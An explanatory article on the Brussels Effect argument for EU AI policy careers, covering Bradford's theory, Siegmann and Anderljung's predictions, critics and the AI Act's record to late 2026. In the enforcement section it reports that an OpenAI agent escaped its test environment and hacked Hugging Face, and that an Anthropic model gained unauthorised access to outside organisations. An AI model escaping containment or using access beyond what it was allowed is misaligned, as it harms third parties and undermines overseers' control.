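# The Brussels Effect argument for working on AI governance in the European Union

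## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union (EU) rules, in whole or in part, to products or laws outside the EU. Some people concerned about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that improving an EU rule on AI may therefore improve AI products and laws far beyond the EU, because companies will follow the rule in other markets and other governments will copy it. Since 2019, they have used this argument to help decide whether to work on AI policy in Brussels, where the EU's main institutions are based, even though most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

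### The EU and the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts the proposals for most EU laws. Each proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments. According to the European Commission's *Adopting EU law*, Parliament and Council have equal say, and a proposal becomes law only when both agree on the text.

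In *AI policy careers in the EU*, Langosco (2019) drew on interviews with people in and around the EU institutions to report that two or three fairly junior Commission officers may write a given piece of legislation, and that working groups of national civil servants do most of the amending in the Council. This evidence is anecdotal, but it helps explain why anyone would think one person's career could change a law covering some 450 million people.

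The law at issue is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. As the European Commission summarises it, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems are those with uses the Act lists as risky, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or assisting in surgery. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them. Lighter transparency duties require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot and that deepfakes be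 labelled. Most AI in use in the EU, such as spam filters, falls into none of these categories.

The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. These rules are probably the most important part of the Act for anyone worried about advanced AI. Every provider of such a model must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Providers must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks" if their model may pose them because it is very capable or very widely used. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can comply. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises providers and can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines.

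### Bradford's theory

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the Brussels Effect. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU shapes global commerce in fields from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment, without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) used this argument to challenge the common view of the EU as a declining power. One of her examples is that American children stopped finding soft-plastic toys in their McDonald's meals because of EU rules.

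Before the Brussels Effect, scholars of regulation described a "California Effect", in which companies met California's strict environmental standards in order to sell there, then found it cheaper to build everything to those standards. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argued that this earlier work explained too little because it relied on market size and economies of scale. Many large economies do not set rules for the world. She proposed five conditions, all necessary for a jurisdiction to do so.

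For the Brussels Effect to occur, a jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large that foreign companies would lose too much money by staying away. It also needs institutions with the expertise and powers to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must apply to "inelastic" targets, such as consumers, which are unlikely to move away to escape them as capital can. Finally, production must be "non-divisible", meaning that it is legally impossible, technically difficult or uneconomic for a company to keep different standards for different markets.

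The United States also has a large market and capable regulators. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) attributed its smaller influence to a lack of will to regulate since the early 1990s and a focus on finance, a sector that can relocate. She also said that non-divisibility is the most useful of the five conditions for analysis, because it explains why companies follow some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a merger has to satisfy the strictest authority. With privacy, the obstacle is more often technical, because engineers build data protection into a product from the start. Some companies could easily offer different versions of their products in different markets but don't, because they want a single global brand or would rather not tell other customers that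 Europeans get better treatment.

A de facto effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. A de jure effect occurs when governments outside the EU adopt rules influenced by EU law. In Bradford's account, the first often leads to the second, because exporters that already meet the EU standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals that have not had to pay to comply. Governments also copy EU law for their own reasons. It is detailed, is available in many languages, and can save a country with a small civil service a great deal of work. But Bradford thinks the de facto effect often occurs without the de jure one, with global businesses following EU rules while other countries' laws stay the same.

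Bradford's boldest claim is that the stricter regulator's rules prevail even if two great powers disagree about what the rules should be, but only when the conditions hold. Her cases come from chemicals, food, competition and privacy, and whether AI resembles them is a separate question.

### How it became an argument about careers

The careers argument developed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Langosco's 2019 guide described an EU career as a bet on commercial standards and trade policy, where the EU has real powers. National governments keep most of foreign and defence policy. The bet was attractive partly because EU standards spread beyond the EU. Langosco cited the Brussels Effect and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which companies and governments around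 the world were adopting in practice.

The same year, *How Europe might matter for AI governance* (Torges, 2019) described ways Europe could influence AI development, including both halves of the Brussels Effect. Torges wrote that multinational companies often find it easier to comply everywhere than region by region, and that other jurisdictions may model their rules on the EU's, as China and California appeared to have done with the GDPR. But Torges thought the best reason to work in Europe was probably personal fit and comparative advantage, not the Brussels Effect, and found the more general reasons "fairly weak". The post also left open for researchers how often other governments had copied EU technology rules apart from the GDPR.

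By January 2022 the Brussels Effect had become more prominent. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a forum post by an author who signs as Nicolas (2022), listed it first among the arguments for EU work because it would "multiply the impact" of EU decisions on companies and regulators worldwide. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Nicolas did not try to weigh the arguments against each other, so the order is weak evidence of their relative strength. But Nicolas did record that the arguments had already affected career and funding decisions. The preliminary answer to whether the effect would hold for AI seemed to be yes, and a paper on the subject was on its way.

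Of the fourteen items in Michael Aird's *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'*, last edited in January 2023, nine date from 2022, when the AI Act was under negotiation. Aird (2022), in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, recalled that earlier pieces mostly looked at the Brussels Effect and little else. Writing under a pen name, JOMG_Monnet (2022) observed in *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy* that the EU generally lacks cutting-edge AI developers, and so expected the AI Act's largest impact to come from "a Brussels effect of sorts". On that view, an EU rule that affects only the EU does not reach most of the people building the most capable systems.

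The forthcoming paper, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), appeared in August 2022 as a report of about ninety pages. Charlotte Siegmann was then a predoctoral fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Markus Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They started from Bradford's theory but used "Brussels Effect" more loosely, to mean any spread of EU rules, even if it is partial or not caused by market forces. This broader definition makes a Brussels Effect easier to find, so finding one is less informative. They tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules.

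The report is about whether EU rules will spread, which ones, and by what route. It contains no career advice. The closest it comes is the remark that designing the rules well becomes globally important if they are going to spread. Alongside the report, Siegmann and Anderljung published a separate supplement, which they described as speculation beyond the report's scope, and there they drew the implication for where people should work. They said that one of their main reasons for doing the research was to understand the value of EU policy work for reducing risks from advanced AI, and they cited the posts by Torges and Nicolas as sources for the argument.

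The argument continued to appear in career advice after the negotiations ended. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024) mentions raising the odds of a de jure effect as a possible purpose of an EU policy job.

### The four premises

The supplement has the clearest statement of the argument. Lightly reworded, it runs:

1. The EU's rules will affect how advanced AI turns out, at least in the jurisdictions they reach.
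2. People can influence the EU's AI rules so that advanced AI has better effects, at least in those jurisdictions.
3. The EU's AI rules will spread globally through the Brussels Effect.
4. If premises 1, 2 and 3 hold, then people who want to shape AI's impact on the world should try to improve those rules.

Therefore, people who want to shape AI's impact on the world should try to improve the EU's AI rules.

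Siegmann and Anderljung thought premises 1, 2 and 4 were likely true. They were unsure about premise 3, diffusion, and wrote the report to test it.

They argued only briefly for the other premises. They accepted that EU rules would affect advanced AI because the rules looked set to be fairly strict. It was hard to tell what the effect would be, but a law that pushed companies towards more transparency, for example, might in turn shape research worldwide. They accepted that people could improve the rules because, although it is difficult to know what good AI regulation looks like, enough effort ought to produce something better than the existing draft. The draft had obvious room for improvement in 2022. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 set no specific requirements for general-purpose models, and the supplement listed whether to cover them as a particularly important question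 still under discussion. The authors also pointed readers to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies whose technical standards would do much to determine what the Act means in practice.

Apart from diffusion, they called premise 4 the trickiest. It says what people *should* do, which depends on what else they could be doing. Even if EU rules matter and spread, and years of skilled effort can improve them, though only at the margin, someone with the same skills might still do far more good elsewhere. The first three premises can all be true without settling this question, and the authors did not claim to have settled it.

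The value of improving an EU rule is roughly the size of the improvement times the amount of AI development and use that ends up following the rule. Premises 1 and 2 concern the improvement, and both include the hedge "at least in the jurisdictions" affected, so EU work has some value even if no rules spread. Diffusion increases the amount of AI development and use that follows the rule. That adds very little value if the improvement is close to nothing, and it spreads the damage if the change makes the rule worse.

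Premise 3 is also stronger than the report's finding. The premise is that EU rules will spread globally, but the report found that parts of them probably would, to some extent and in some places. So the argument fully holds only if the parts that spread are also the parts that bear on advanced AI. Siegmann and Anderljung saw the first half of this problem, that the spread might be only partial. They noted that anyone who had expected full worldwide compliance with EU rules should value EU work less after reading their report.

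### Whether diffusion is desirable

A person who accepts all this could try to improve EU rules, or to make them spread further (or less, if the rules are bad). The four premises support improving the rules, but helping them spread also requires assuming that a stronger Brussels Effect would be good. Siegmann and Anderljung are about 75% confident that it would be, based on their overall judgement rather than a calculation.

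Competition between countries weighed most in favour. People often fear that governments will weaken their AI rules to attract companies, and that companies will comply with the weakest rules on offer. A de facto effect counters this by making it profitable for companies to follow stricter rules than they have to. It also makes regulating easier for other governments, since rules that their companies already follow add little new burden. Similar rules in many countries could also give the leading AI laboratories, and the governments overseeing them, a shared understanding of the risks and how to address them, and reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

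If much of the world adopts one set of rules and they turn out to be inadequate, the same uniformity makes them harder to change and leaves fewer alternatives to learn from. A mediocre EU regime might also crowd out a better one that another country would have written.

Two further considerations could count for or against diffusion. First, the authors assumed that regulation slows AI development, though clearer rules might speed up some of it, and they expected companies to favour systems that can meet EU requirements cheaply. Whether that is welcome depends on the requirements. Second, the report suggests that EU rules are likely to reach American companies more than Chinese ones, because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly do not operate abroad. Someone who cares which country leads in AI may count that against diffusion. The authors raised this as a question but did not answer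 it.

They were more confident in work to improve EU rules than in work to spread them, and they expected it to be more valuable. This is presumably because the value of spreading a rule depends on how good the rule is, while a better rule helps people in the EU even if no one else adopts it, and helps more people if others do.

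## Why would companies and governments outside the EU follow its AI rules?

The third premise, that EU rules will spread, depends on companies having a reason to follow rules they could legally ignore. Siegmann and Anderljung look for that reason in two decisions that a multinational company makes when the EU passes a new rule. First, it decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it has to build a version of its product that complies. It then decides whether to sell that version in other countries too (non-differentiation) or keep a separate version for them (differentiation). A de facto effect occurs only if the company stays and does not differentiate.

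Companies that sell in only one region never have to decide whether to follow EU rules in other markets. EU rules on chemicals spread widely because the chemical industry is global, while EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell close to home.

### The company's calculation

A company that stays in the EU pays the one-off cost of complying there whatever it does elsewhere, so that cost drops out of the second decision. What matters is profit outside the EU. In symbols, the company sells one version everywhere if

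$$R_c - V_c > R_n - V_n - F - D$$

$R_c$ and $R_n$ are its revenues outside the EU from the compliant and the non-compliant version. $V_c$ and $V_n$ are the variable costs of compliance for each, which grow with sales. $F$ is the fixed cost of making a separate version meet other countries' rules, and $D$ is the duplication cost of building and maintaining two versions. Rearranged, the condition is easier to read:

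$$(R_n - R_c) + (V_c - V_n) < F + D$$

The left side is the cost to the company of selling the compliant version abroad, from lost sales and extra compliance work. The right side is the cost of a second version.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling the EU-compliant version outside the EU would cost a company €15 million, made up of €10 million in lost sales, because some customers prefer the unrestricted version, and €5 million in compliance. If the EU rule affects how the company trains its model, a second version might cost €25 million. The company would then save €10 million by selling the compliant version everywhere, including in Texas. But if it can meet the rule by turning on a setting only for European users, at a cost of €3 million, it would save €12 million by doing that instead, and customers elsewhere would get the unrestricted version.

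The Brussels Effect model assumes that a product that satisfies EU law also satisfies other countries' laws. If another country passes an incompatible rule, a company that sells in both places needs a second version anyway.

The gap between €25 million and €3 million depends mostly on when the two versions have to split. A developer typically designs a system, collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for a particular use, tests it and adds an interface. Early forking means splitting the product near the start of this process. A rule requiring more representative training data may leave a company with two separately trained models if it wants to keep its old one. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves requires only a line of text for European visitors. When the rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla could fork late, so it restricted Autopilot in Europe with a software update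 and left its cars elsewhere alone.

Early forking, or developing separate models for the EU and other markets from an early stage, is especially expensive in AI because training a large model costs far more than serving another customer. It also divides the data from customers that companies use to improve their products.

But an industry with high fixed costs can still face compliance costs that grow with sales. Social media companies need more content moderators as they gain users, and one 2021 estimate put Facebook's total between 15,000 and 35,000. The cost of human oversight for high-risk AI systems could also grow with sales. The more staff a company needs for each new market, the more it saves by complying only in the EU.

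### Five factors

Siegmann and Anderljung reworked Bradford's five conditions into five factors that affect these decisions. They replaced market size with "favourable market properties", which include whether multinationals dominate the market and whether a few large companies do. Large companies can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales, and a few of them can more easily settle on the same approach, so that none loses out to a less scrupulous rival.

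*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* estimated in 2022 that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, roughly its share of world output. Estimates based on AI spending and on the software market were 20% and 22%, though the paper's conclusion gives a looser range of 5 to 20% of AI spending. The Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk, and many of those are for governments, which tend to buy locally. The size of the market elsewhere matters too. If the company in the example had twice as many customers outside the EU, selling them the compliant version would cost €30 million and a second version would still cost €25 million, so the company would make two versions.

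The second factor, stringency, is similar to Bradford's. An EU rule can spread abroad only if it is stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect, though it doesn't have to be stricter in every respect.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" divides Bradford's regulatory capacity into expertise, coherence, the power to punish violations, and regulating before others do. Expertise matters because a badly written rule can be needlessly expensive to follow. The draft AI Act required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which is nearly impossible. Enforcement matters because a company that can ignore a rule in the EU has no reason to follow it elsewhere. The draft allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but the Commission planned for only 1 to 25 extra staff in each member state. Regulating first helps because companies that have already paid to meet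 the EU's rules may stick with them when another country passes different ones.

They broadened inelasticity, which had referred to whether a rule's targets can move away, to include how much sales would fall, in the EU and elsewhere, if compliance made products more expensive or worse. The Commission estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had ordered estimated up to 17%. European consumers are unlikely to move abroad to avoid these costs, but companies may launch later in Europe or invest less there. Outside the EU, compliant products have to compete with non-compliant ones. Compliance could still help sales if customers take it as a sign of quality, particularly for systems whose safety or fairness they cannot judge for themselves.

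Last, they replaced Bradford's non-divisibility condition with the cost comparison above. This is probably their most useful change, because almost any software can be divided if a company will pay enough to do it. The comparison also shows how much a company's existing habits matter, since one that already runs separate systems for different regions pays little extra to keep them separate.

A rule can even force companies to make a separate version of a product for the EU. The draft Act called for training data that reflected the place where a system would be used. In *Policy Debate* (2022), an online discussion hosted by the Berlin think tank SNV, Anderljung warned that requiring companies to retrain their models on EU data alone could strongly undermine a de facto effect.

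### Why governments might copy the rules

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for a de jure effect. They expected the most from the "blueprint" channel, in which a government copies an EU rule because it seems to meet the government's own goals. Some governments copy a rule before anyone knows whether it works, and others wait for results. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" had already influenced the AI principles that 42 countries signed at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

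The EU can spread its rules multilaterally, through negotiations and international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It has long been influential there, partly because its system for setting product standards is more centralised than the American one. It might have less influence over AI standards, because the United States and China increasingly treat them as a matter of national security.

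The de facto channel, which Bradford emphasises, is lobbying by exporters. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear reported case of this for an EU rule, an environmental management scheme whose supporters helped turn it into an ISO standard in 1996. The heads of Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft have called for an American law like the GDPR, but it is hard to tell how much lobbying followed. American state rules, especially California's, have spread this way more often.

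Conditionality means the EU rewards countries for adopting similar rules. Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to a country whose protections the Commission judges adequate, and Japan received this status after it strengthened its privacy law. The draft AI Act offered no such reward, so this channel was given little weight.

A foreign law that resembles the EU's is weak evidence of a de jure effect, since both governments may have been responding to the same problem. California passed a law requiring some bots to identify themselves in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so a later chatbot law elsewhere may owe more to California than to the EU. A copied law may also change little. More than a dozen countries modeled laws on the EU's 1985 product liability directive, but Europeans rarely sue under it, and there is little sign of litigation in the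 countries that copied it.

### What they predicted in 2022

The predictions concern the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the final Act. For the de facto effect they were:

| Type of rule | De facto effect | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Possible | If it covers social media recommendations and forces deep changes |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition by police | Unlikely | They mostly bind governments |
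| High-risk: medical devices, toys, machinery | Likely | Global production lines, if the requirements are new |
| High-risk: hiring and managing workers | Plausible | If customers see compliance as quality and the market is not too regional |
| High-risk: biometric identification, legal software | Possible | If EU requirements become the gold standard |
| High-risk: credit scoring, education, policing, infrastructure | Unlikely | Regional markets and government buyers |
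| General-purpose models | Likely for some | If the Act covers them or compliance requires early forking |
| Transparency duties | Likely for some, but perhaps weak | If customers value disclosure |

Siegmann and Anderljung found the de jure effect harder to predict. They were unsure whether other governments would copy the Act's bans and transparency duties, but more confident that they would copy its requirements for high-risk systems. Governments may disagree about which uses of AI are risky, but any government that regulates risky uses has to decide what to require, and it can start from the EU's list. They thought the adoption of these requirements could be the Act's most important effect abroad.

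Requirements also differ in how easily they spread. Once a company has documented a system, it costs almost nothing to give the documents to customers elsewhere. A risk management process is also mostly a fixed cost. If that process reveals a fault in the European product, the company may feel obliged to fix it everywhere, partly because an American court could ask why it hadn't.

The argument about general-purpose models matters most for advanced AI. Even if the Act did not cover these models directly, a business building a hiring tool on a large language model might need the model's developer to meet some of the requirements, and could write that into the contract. But developers could refuse such customers. OpenAI's guidelines for its GPT-3 language model already prohibited using it to help decide who gets credit or a job.

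By Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning, the final AI Act's requirement that companies assess a model's systemic risks should benefit people everywhere, because users outside the EU get the same model that was tested. A filter on the model's answers may not protect those users, because the company can turn it off outside the EU.

They expected the de facto effect to be strongest in the United States, because large American technology companies sell heavily both there and in the EU. They thought Congress was unlikely to copy the Act, and that a federal law would most plausibly come about through the states. If California and others passed EU-like rules, companies that had fought those rules might then ask for a single national law.

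They thought a de facto effect was less likely in China than in the United States, partly because companies active both in China and abroad tend to have separate products already, as ByteDance does with TikTok. They thought a de jure effect was more likely, because China has often borrowed from EU law, including on competition, chemicals and privacy. But they did not expect China to copy limits on the state's own use of AI. China had also regulated some areas before the EU, with rules on recommendation algorithms in early 2022.

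### The data-protection precedent

The best evidence that a European digital rule can spread comes from privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered American users the GDPR rights to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, which extended the law's reach to companies with no European customers. There is also good evidence that other governments have copied EU privacy law. A 2012 study of 33 privacy laws outside Europe found that 19 contained at least seven of the ten elements that distinguished the EU's 1995 privacy directive from earlier international agreements.

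The 58% figure shows that the effect was substantial but far from complete. On its own, it doesn't show how many sites would have offered these rights without the GDPR. Companies have also chosen to give users outside Europe different privacy terms. WhatsApp, for example, introduced some of the most criticised parts of its 2021 privacy update only outside Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung questioned how far the GDPR precedent carries over to AI. Privacy rules govern how a company collects and stores data, which is one of the first steps in building a product, so a company that wants a separate EU version has to split its product early in development. The GDPR also has a wider reach than the AI Act, since it applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor them, and it rewards countries with similar laws. The GDPR is therefore probably closer to a best case for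 the Brussels Effect than to a typical one.

### The critics

Two months before the report appeared, Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had made a more modest forecast in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He argued that the Act's rules would spread through international platforms but much less through local software. LinkedIn would struggle to make a separate European version of its algorithms for recommending job candidates, because they learn from one worldwide network of users. A company that builds hiring software for individual employers may already make a different model for each job opening and language, so it can follow the Act for its European models and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, for the rest.

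This is another way of describing early forking, since the hiring company has already forked its product. In the SNV debate with Engler, Anderljung largely accepted the distinction and wondered whether they disagreed only about how to summarise their views. Much depends on facts about companies that outsiders can't easily see. Both thought Uber would probably spread EU rules if it used one algorithm worldwide to assign rides, and would do so much less if it used many, but neither knew which it did.

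Engler's Brookings paper predicted that websites would tell users everywhere when they are talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is trivial and nobody would build a second chatbot to avoid it. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that showing the notice only to Europeans is trivial too. Since both options cost almost nothing, comparing their costs gives no firm answer, and small considerations such as reputation decide.

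Engler also questioned whether the EU would really set the rules for regulated products. European standards bodies work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments take part. American makers of medical devices, whose largest export market is the EU, have long helped to shape the European standards they follow. Engler said in the SNV debate that whether to call this a Brussels Effect is a matter of definition. For anyone trying to improve the rules, though, it means that the companies bound by them are already helping to write them.

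*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the Act will probably spread, and that this is a problem. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law. That approach treats a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty machine, but not for harms that are hard to measure or that build up from many small wrongs. It also leaves private standards bodies and companies to work out what protecting a right means in practice. Countries that copy the Act would copy these weaknesses too, which could make it harder for the EU to correct them later by treaty. The paper is about rights, but rare and unprecedented AI accidents are also hard to measure this way.

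Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, expects governments to watch one another's experiments with AI rules and copy selectively (*Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, 2025). Crum doubts that this process is best described as the EU exporting its rules, since the EU would also learn from other governments. Crum gives three reasons why AI differs from earlier digital cases. Its risks are much more uncertain than those of, say, data collection. Companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products. And the market may not end up dominated by a few large companies.

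The first reason is the strongest, since governments that don't yet know what works have less reason to settle on one approach. The second could just as easily help EU rules spread, and Siegmann and Anderljung counted it as a reason to expect that they would. The third seems weakest for the most capable general-purpose models, which are so expensive to develop that few companies can compete. Part of the dispute is also over what counts as a "Brussels Effect". Crum uses the term only for cases where the EU is widely recognised as the world's rule-setter, while Siegmann and Anderljung would include a government borrowing a single useful requirement.

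## Has the AI Act spread as predicted?

By December 2026 the AI Act had spread less than Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions might suggest, mostly because the rules they were most confident about do not apply yet, even inside the EU. The best evidence of a de facto effect comes from the rules for general-purpose AI models. This supports the argument for working on AI governance in the EU, since those rules are the most relevant to advanced AI. A few governments have borrowed the Act's structure, but hardly any have copied it closely.

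| 2022 prediction | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in products: de facto effect likely | Duties start in August 2028 | Not yet testable |
| Hiring, biometric and legal software: plausible or possible | Duties start in December 2027 | Not yet testable |
| Credit scoring, education, policing, infrastructure: unlikely | Duties start in December 2027 | Not yet testable |
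| General-purpose models: likely for some | Most leading Western developers signed the Code of Practice | Partly borne out |
| Transparency duties: likely for some, perhaps weak | Duties began in August 2026; China and California have similar rules | Too early to tell |
| Ban on manipulation: possible | Enforcement began in August 2026 | Not yet testable |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition: unlikely | No clear case of spread | Borne out so far |
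| Other governments copy the high-risk requirements | South Korea and Vietnam have similar laws; close copies are rare | Partly borne out |
| Congress does not copy the Act | No general federal AI law | Borne out |
| China is more likely than the US to copy the Act | China regulates AI piece by piece, with its own rules | Not borne out so far |

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The strongest prediction of a de facto Brussels Effect concerned medical devices, machinery and toys, which companies tend to build for a global market. Nobody can check it properly before August 2028, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for these products.

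It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's briefing *The EU AI Omnibus* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to another law firm's briefing, Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to start six days later.

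Those systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and high-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. 高 (2026) gives both dates in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and notes that the Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Kingsley Napley judged that the Omnibus left the Act's overall structure and ambition unchanged.

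The postponement doesn't show that the 2022 predictions were wrong. A company designing a medical scanner to sell in 2029 may already be building it to EU requirements for every market, though outsiders can't easily observe this. But the delay weakens two of the reasons for expecting a Brussels Effect. The EU loses some of the advantage of regulating first, and a company that has seen one deadline move may wait to see whether the next one holds.

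Enforcement is also uncertain. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so.

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

For general-purpose AI models, the 2022 prediction depended partly on whether the Act would cover them. It does, and their providers have had duties under it since August 2025. The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models.

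Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's later list has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The Commission adds that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Meta refused the whole Code, saying that it set Europe "down the wrong path", and no Chinese company signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show in some other way that they do.

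A signature is therefore weak evidence of a de facto effect. It shows the AI Office how a company intends to comply with a law that already binds it in the EU. Much of the safety chapter should still benefit people outside the EU, since they usually get the same model. That includes protection against theft, because a stolen model is as dangerous to them as to people in the EU.

It is harder to tell whether the EU caused any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force. These frameworks are similar to the documents described in the Code, so a developer that uses one framework worldwide today may be continuing what it did before. The EU's contribution is more likely to be that a regulator can now demand the documents and penalise a company that stops following them. That would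 matter a great deal if competition tempted developers to weaken their promises, but it is a different effect from getting them to adopt frameworks in the first place.

### What has the AI Office done?

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. People worried about advanced AI would list much the same risks.

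The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine for not answering.

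Two incidents that summer provided a harder test. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

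Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing. If they are right, this is a serious gap for anyone who values the Act as protection against advanced AI, because a highly capable model may do its worst damage before its developer sells it. The Act's force comes from access to the EU market, so it is weakest when a model is not yet on that market.

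In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

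By late November the AI Office was still asking questions. Questions can change a company's behaviour, particularly if it has to give written answers that it may later have to defend. If OpenAI or Anthropic contained its agents better as a result, people everywhere would benefit. But the Office is small for the job. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from OpenAI to China's DeepSeek. Nobody yet knows whether it would order a leading American developer to change a model, or how the developer would respond.

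### Do companies withhold or alter products in the EU?

A company can also respond to EU rules by staying out of the EU market, launching there later or making a separate European version. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, says that some American companies responded to earlier digital laws, such as the Digital Services Act for online platforms, by redesigning only the services they offer in the EU.

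AI companies have also delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, about four months after it opened in the United States and Britain. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until spring 2025. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU.

These cases show that differentiation is practical even for expensive AI products. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because all three companies made their decisions before it entered into force, and the disputes were mainly about privacy or competition law. Google and Apple also eventually launched their products in the EU. A delay of a few months disadvantages European users, but the company still has a reason to comply.

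Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had gained access to Mythos after a wait of months. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so EU rules probably did not cause the wait. The episode does show that a large consumer market gives little leverage when a developer isn't offering the model to consumers.

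### Transparency duties and bans

The duties on chatbots and deepfakes have applied since 2 August 2026. AI-generated content also needs a machine-readable mark, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to add one. The European Commission says more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code of practice on marking and labelling. OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses both a record of origin attached to the file and an invisible watermark.

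If OpenAI also marks images for users in Brazil, it would be difficult to say how much the AI Act is responsible. This could be the de facto effect that Siegmann and Anderljung thought likely for some products, but a company that marks everything is also satisfying other governments. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and California passed its own law on the subject in 2024.

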